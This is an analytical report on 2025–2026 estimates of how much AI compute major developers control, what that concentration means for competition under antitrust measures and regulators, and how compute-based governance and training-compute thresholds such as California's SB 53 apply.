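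### Weak inputs

Anthropic's power figure for 2025 comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts that year and OpenAI had 1.9, as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI was arguing that Anthropic was short of compute, so any bias probably makes the figure too low. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips draw about half of Anthropic's power, which gives an average of 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e. An error in the Trainium2 share would matter less than an error in the gigawatts, because raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

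Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a smaller fleet of about 680,000 H100e, but that is probably too low. The bill was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while the memo put Anthropic's power at about 74% of OpenAI's. The 680,000 figure assumes that Anthropic got as much compute per dollar as OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites alone gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips and TPUs. In April 2026, Anthropic said it used more than a million Trainium2s, or at least 656,000 H100e. Cheaper chips and a rush of spending late in the year could explain the small bill.

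For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69%, or 3.42 million, were operating. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. Some of that half is DeepMind's too, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

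3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Only the 50-50 split comes from Google, and it isn't clear whether Google was dividing chips, power or money. Epoch AI has some evidence for the other two numbers. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic needed under 1 million H100e to serve all its customers, so business use of Gemini probably took less than half of the cloud division's roughly 2 million. Google's parent company also spent almost $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. But SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used 40% of all Google's compute. If half went to the cloud business, that would leave 10% for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else.

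The split at Meta is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e in operation, and attributes 52% of them, plus about 90,000 rented H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending included items unrelated to AI. Later that year it began hiring AI researchers aggressively and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Industry analysts guessed on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI calls its estimate "vibe-sy" and gives a range of 33% to 80% for the lab's share.

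### Do the five use less than half of the world's compute?

In May 2026, before the dataset came out, Josh You argued in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that these five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The September medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, but the developers' total should be compared only with chips in operation, and the number of those depends on the deployment lag.

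| Deployment lag | Operating worldwide (million H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 31% |
| One quarter | 16 | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 | 51% |

A lag of two quarters seems to refute the claim only if the 6.1 million is left unchanged. That figure assumes a lag of about one quarter for Google and Meta, and a longer lag means they had fewer chips running. With two quarters, Google's operating share falls to 55% and Meta's to 62%. The estimate for DeepMind then drops to about 1.26 million and the one for Meta Superintelligence Labs to about 0.84 million, which leaves the five with 5.6 million between them, or 47%. The estimate for OpenAI would also fall slightly, because its fleet would include fewer of the efficient Blackwell chips.

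So the claim holds, but only narrowly if the lag is long. With a one-quarter lag, the five would need 8 million H100e to reach half. They would have 8.8 million if all five were at the top of their intervals, but that is very unlikely.

There is little evidence on how long chips take to be installed after Nvidia records their sale. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Those figures exclude the time chips first spend with server makers. Overheating racks also delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025. A typical lag of one quarter seems reasonable for the end of 2025, and two quarters looks pessimistic.

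The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller language-model developers, open models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models, and Epoch AI has no estimate of how much compute these projects use.

### How fast the leaders' share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of operating compute at the end of 2025, again with a one-quarter lag. Josh You expects this share to rise quickly. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so the leaders' share would grow by a third each year. Starting from a round 20%:

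share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)), which Josh You rounds to 2.5, and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, the two companies could hardly grow faster than the supply of chips. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry's capital spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually. Josh You thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

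How quickly a developer's share of the world's compute changes depends heavily on the gap between its compute growth rate and the world's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in late 2026 that the compute sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while annual compute spending was growing fourfold at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, Anthropic's share would double in 1.5 years and OpenAI's in 3.8. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to roughly triple its compute bill in 2026, to $50 billion.

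Spending has become a worse guide to compute in 2026, as Anthropic's deals with SpaceX show. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 provided about half of the Colossus compute that xAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX still owns the chips, but estimates of compute by user now count them under Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites, of which at most 1.1 million were left for its own AI division. Google then agreed to rent about 280,000 more from October.

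Google is paying $920 million a month for these chips, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. That is much more than the roughly $1.34 Epoch AI assumed for Meta's long-term cloud contracts in 2025.

Anthropic later expanded its SpaceX deals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts their value at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027, so several hundred thousand H100e could change users within a few months.

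Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $39.5 billion a year. At a long-term price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, this would pay for 3.4 million H100e. But $5 billion of the quarter's total went on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than long-term capacity, according to the company's stock-market filing, quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If the short-term compute cost $4.50 an hour, the total would pay for only about 2.2 million H100e, so applying the long-term price to the whole bill would overstate Anthropic's compute by more than half.

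Anthropic would have 5% to 8% of the world's roughly 44 million H100e in July 2026, compared with about 7% of operating compute at the end of 2025. This estimate is too rough to refute the projection, but it means that Anthropic's rapid growth in spending isn't enough to show that its share is rising.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025) had earlier predicted that the leaders' share would grow, in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean estimated each developer's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and forecast it for the end of 2027. The table adds what each developer's share would have been at the end of 2025 if it had changed at a steady rate between those dates. The last column divides Epoch AI's medians by the 20 million H100e sold, because Dean's totals also count chips produced and don't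 allow for deployment lag.

| Developer | Dean, end of 2024 | Steady path, end of 2025 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 20% |
| Google's frontier AI work | 6% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 11% |
| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 12% |
| Total | 21% | 30% | 31% | 65% |

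One year into the three-year forecast, Dean's predictions were close for every company. Dean also expected the world to have 18 million H100e by then, 10% less than Epoch AI's estimate. The starting points were less accurate. For example, Dean estimated that Anthropic had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well above Epoch AI's interval. The next two years are a harder test, because the five companies would have to double their combined share for the forecast to hold.

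The forecast for xAI already looks wrong. Dean assumed that xAI would use all the compute it owned, and its forecast 12% share of the 100 million H100e expected by the end of 2027 would be 12 million. But Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, and SpaceX is renting out part of its fleet to competitors.

Dean also assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would be the leading company in 2027, with almost twice Anthropic's compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

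## Judging what the concentration means for competition and governance

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For the seven companies named in Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025, from Google down to xAI, the sum is:

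25² + 17² + 13² + 11² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 1,254

Eight owners of equal size would give almost the same figure. The sum leaves out Chinese customers and the "all others" group, because each contains many companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has no full breakdown of the second group, but even if each group were a single company, the index would only rise to 1,568.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Chip ownership is well below that, at 1,254, and would stay below it even if Amazon and Microsoft merged. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, here 2 × 17 × 13 = 442, which would bring the index to 1,696.

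### Why chip ownership is not a market

The low index is weak evidence of healthy competition, because competition law defines a market as products that customers could substitute for one another, and many AI chips are not for sale or rent at all. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta, the fourth-largest owner, has no cloud division. The SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has only recently begun selling spare capacity, on terms that let it take the chips back for its own researchers.

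The result depends heavily on which chips count as available to customers. The table gives the index under several definitions, all using the same ownership shares.

| Chips counted | Index |
|---|---|
| All AI chips worldwide | about 1,250 |
| Without Meta, xAI and Chinese customers | about 1,700 |
| The same, but with only half of Google's chips | about 1,400 |
| Only Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave | about 2,700 |

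The third row reflects Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. The last row assumes that none of the smaller owners offers customers a real alternative, which is too pessimistic. A regulator could defend a figure on either side of 1,800, so anyone who cites an index for AI compute should state which chips it covers.

Owning the most AI chips also doesn't necessarily mean having the most market power. Google owns more than any other company, but the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) put its 2024 share of infrastructure cloud services (rented processing, storage and networking) in the UK and the European Economic Area at only 5% to 10%, compared with 30% to 40% each for Microsoft and Amazon's AWS. Even the low ends of these three ranges give an index of 1,825, before counting any other provider.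 By the American standard, ordinary cloud infrastructure in Europe is highly concentrated, while world ownership of AI chips is not.

A concentration index also can't show whether companies that rent chips compete with their suppliers. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX and sells models that compete with theirs. A supplier usually wants its customers to grow, but it has mixed motives when it also competes with them.

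### The case that rivals are shut out

Entry is expensive and getting more so. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth about $7 billion. The paper found that the hardware cost of the leading system had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. If that continued, the leading system in June 2030 would cost about $200 billion. A newcomer can rent instead of building, but then depends on companies that may own a stake in its competitors.

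The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three such stakes, using internal documents it could compel the companies to hand over. Its 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, lists investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The deals required the developers to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. Some also gave the cloud company exclusive rights or preferential treatment.

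FTC staff described two ways this could hurt competitors. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit the compute it offers to other developers. A developer tied to one cloud company might be unable to buy from smaller cloud companies, which would then struggle to grow into real alternatives. Staff also found that the cloud companies learned a lot about their partners. One received weekly data on revenue trends, and at least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

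The documents contain some direct evidence of crowding out. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups, which needed GPUs in short bursts but couldn't commit to long contracts. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. However, this happened during a severe shortage, which would have made it harder for small customers to get GPUs even if no cloud company owned a stake in another company.

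In their report, the FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which a second commissioner joined, supported the report only in part. Ferguson became the agency's chairman days later. The law firm Troutman's analysis, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

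The British authority, the CMA, went further in July 2025, when it concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA recommended investigating whether the two companies have "strategic market status", a designation that would let it impose rules on each of them. According to Reuters (2025), Microsoft replied that the report "misses the mark again". In spring 2026 the CMA was still reviewing its options, according to its case page, *Cloud services market investigation*.

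The British decision is a finding about competition in the cloud, not about AI chips. The CMA concluded that AI had "yet to materially alter" that competition. It treated rented AI chips as no substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and noted that only a small number of companies, mostly AI developers, rented them.

A year later the European Commission gave AI much more weight. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that AWS and Microsoft's Azure are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), so the Commission relied on their entrenched positions. It also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in businesses' choice of cloud, the Chinese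 technology news site TMTPost reported in *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. The final decision was still a draft at the start of October, but the Commission planned to issue it in November, according to Stan (2026) in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. The companies would then have six months to comply.

The British and European authorities are mainly concerned with businesses that can't easily leave their cloud provider, and neither authority's recommendation targets Google, the largest owner of AI chips. Only the FTC staff looked closely at the separate question of whether owners of AI chips keep rival developers from getting compute.

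### Renting, neoclouds and DeepSeek

The strongest evidence that rivals are not shut out is that the two best-known independent developers keep finding new compute suppliers. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft but has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and, in February 2026, Amazon. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026, as Epoch AI notes, and then SpaceX. A company that wanted to cut off Anthropic's compute would need at least four others to cooperate.

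Smaller developers may be worse off, because large customers can drive up the price of renting GPUs even if cloud providers do nothing to favor them. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

Nvidia also has an interest in keeping the market open, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and Nvidia gains from having other buyers. Sequoia's podcast page *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* summarizes the view of Patel, who co-wrote the 2023 article on the GPU-rich, that Nvidia's chief executive is "bankrolling neoclouds to engineer a multipolar world". In September 2025, for example, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a guarantee makes it easier for a young company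 to borrow money for chips.

This support has probably slowed the concentration of ownership but hasn't reversed it, since the five hyperscalers' share still grew in 2024 and 2025. Neoclouds are not always independent alternatives, because Microsoft rents some of their capacity and passes it on to its own customers. Neoclouds also depend on Nvidia, which is far more dominant than any cloud company. Its 66% share of AI computing capacity sold would by itself give an index of over 4,300 for chipmakers.

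DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual counterexample to the 2023 claim that the GPU-poor would be left behind. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have slower connections between chips than H100s. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

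Others soon disputed the impression this gave. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, but divided them into 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, while the H20 has only about 15% of it. SemiAnalysis's estimate therefore comes to about 24,500 H100e, about half of Wang's figure.

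DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for one training run, and the 50,000 figure is an estimate of all the chips the company could use, so the two figures are compatible. Many people at the time compared the 2,048 chips with all of a competitor's chips, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek had more than 20,000 top chips, so it was GPU-rich by the 2023 definition and is a poor example of a GPU-poor company catching up. It still shows that a developer can come close to the leaders with much less compute, since DeepSeek's 24,500 H100e would have been about 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described open models such as DeepSeek's as not far behind in quality.

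### Does more compute bring the lead?

Google owns the most compute, so it is a good test of whether compute leads to the best models. Kan and colleagues argued in August 2026 that Google DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its chance of ever having the best model again had "dropped to zero". By their count, Google's Gemini models ranked eighth or ninth. Google had just replaced DeepMind's leadership, and several of its best-known researchers were leaving.

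Kan and colleagues blamed a slow, cautious culture and the way Google divided its compute. They estimated that Google would sell Anthropic directly more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from mid-2026 to the end of 2027. Google was also renting Anthropic hundreds of thousands more. SpaceX and Meta, by contrast, could take back the capacity they sold. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, had defended selling to a competitor as a natural result of Google being a "platform company".

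The forecast looks much too confident now. Kan and colleagues did not expect Gemini 4 to reverse the decline, but by December 2026 it was one of the strongest public models, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Their August ranking also relied on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller, faster model that Google released as a stopgap after canceling a larger one. A single month's ranking is a weak test of what a company can do with its chips.

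Their criticism is also weaker evidence about the value of compute than it first seems. DeepMind can use only part of Google's fleet, and Epoch AI estimates that it had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. So if DeepMind fell behind in mid-2026, something other than compute must explain it.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had the most compute of any AI developers at the end of 2025, and a year later they had the strongest public models. Compute is a weaker guide to how the three rank against each other. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and still competes with it for first place. A large amount of compute seems close to necessary for leading, but having the most does not guarantee first place.

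Even this pattern is partly circular, because good models bring in the money that pays for compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company signed its largest compute deals after that.

### Governing through the owners

The concentration that worries competition authorities also makes AI easier to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, owners can deny access to chips, chips can be counted, and very few companies make them. Governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources toward beneficial uses and enforce rules.

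*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes a regulatory role for cloud companies similar to that of banks, which must know their customers and report suspicious transactions. A cloud company could secure the models it hosts, keep records of large users, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off those who break the law. It can do some of this without reading customers' data, because its billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long.

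Seven American companies are estimated to own about 78% of the world's AI computing power. This suggests that the US government could oversee most AI chips by dealing with those companies directly, without the inspectorate it would need if there were thousands of owners.

The remainder is still large enough to matter. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled to China alone would be enough for more than 30 clusters of 20,000 H100s each. The cloud model also relies on the provider and the customer being different companies. When DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips, Google would be checking on itself, and regulators would need another source of information. A customer could also split its work among several cloud providers, none of which would see the total.

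A more basic objection is that rules enforced by chip owners add to the power they already have. Google and SpaceX have chosen to supply Anthropic, but another owner could refuse a developer for commercial or political reasons. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst quoted in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), points to the hyperscalers' influence over "pricing, terms, and availability". A legal duty to screen customers would give chip owners another reason to turn some away, and a newcomer might find it hard to tell whether it was refused for safety or commercial reasons. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed compute governance could threaten privacy and centralize power.

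Governments have few machines of their own to offer instead. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years.

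The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Companies' true share is probably higher, because Google in particular publishes little about its TPUs.

Both sides of this debate accept that chip owners can control who builds advanced AI, but they disagree about whether governments should use that control or try to reduce it. A government could do some of each, for instance by requiring owners to report large users but letting only a court or regulator decide whether to cut off a customer. That would give the state most of the information it wants and leave owners with less discretion.

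### What a threshold on training compute measures

Several laws cover AI developers based on the compute used to train their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

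How long it takes to reach 10²⁶ operations depends on the number of chips. A well-run training job might achieve 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak speed:

time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) seconds

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 585 days |
| 20,000 | 146 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 days |

All four companies would cross the same legal threshold, although the largest has 200 times as many chips as the smallest. Crossing it is therefore a poor indicator of how much compute a company has. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours, or about 217 times a year.

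Each row of the table also represents the same 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million to rent at $2 an hour. A company that owns no chips, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can cross the threshold by renting them. CoreWeave owns far more chips than such a run needs, but renting them out does not make it a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law applies to whoever trains the model.

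A training threshold can also miss strong models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a thirtieth of California's threshold and below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

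A law could measure the stock of chips instead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both measures, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on any computing cluster in one data center with a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. About 50,000 H100s, at their 8-bit speed, would reach the second threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

SB 53 has no equivalent for clusters, so its reports can't replace estimates of who holds the world's compute. It does address the shortage of public computing power by setting up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but that part takes effect only if the state funds it.
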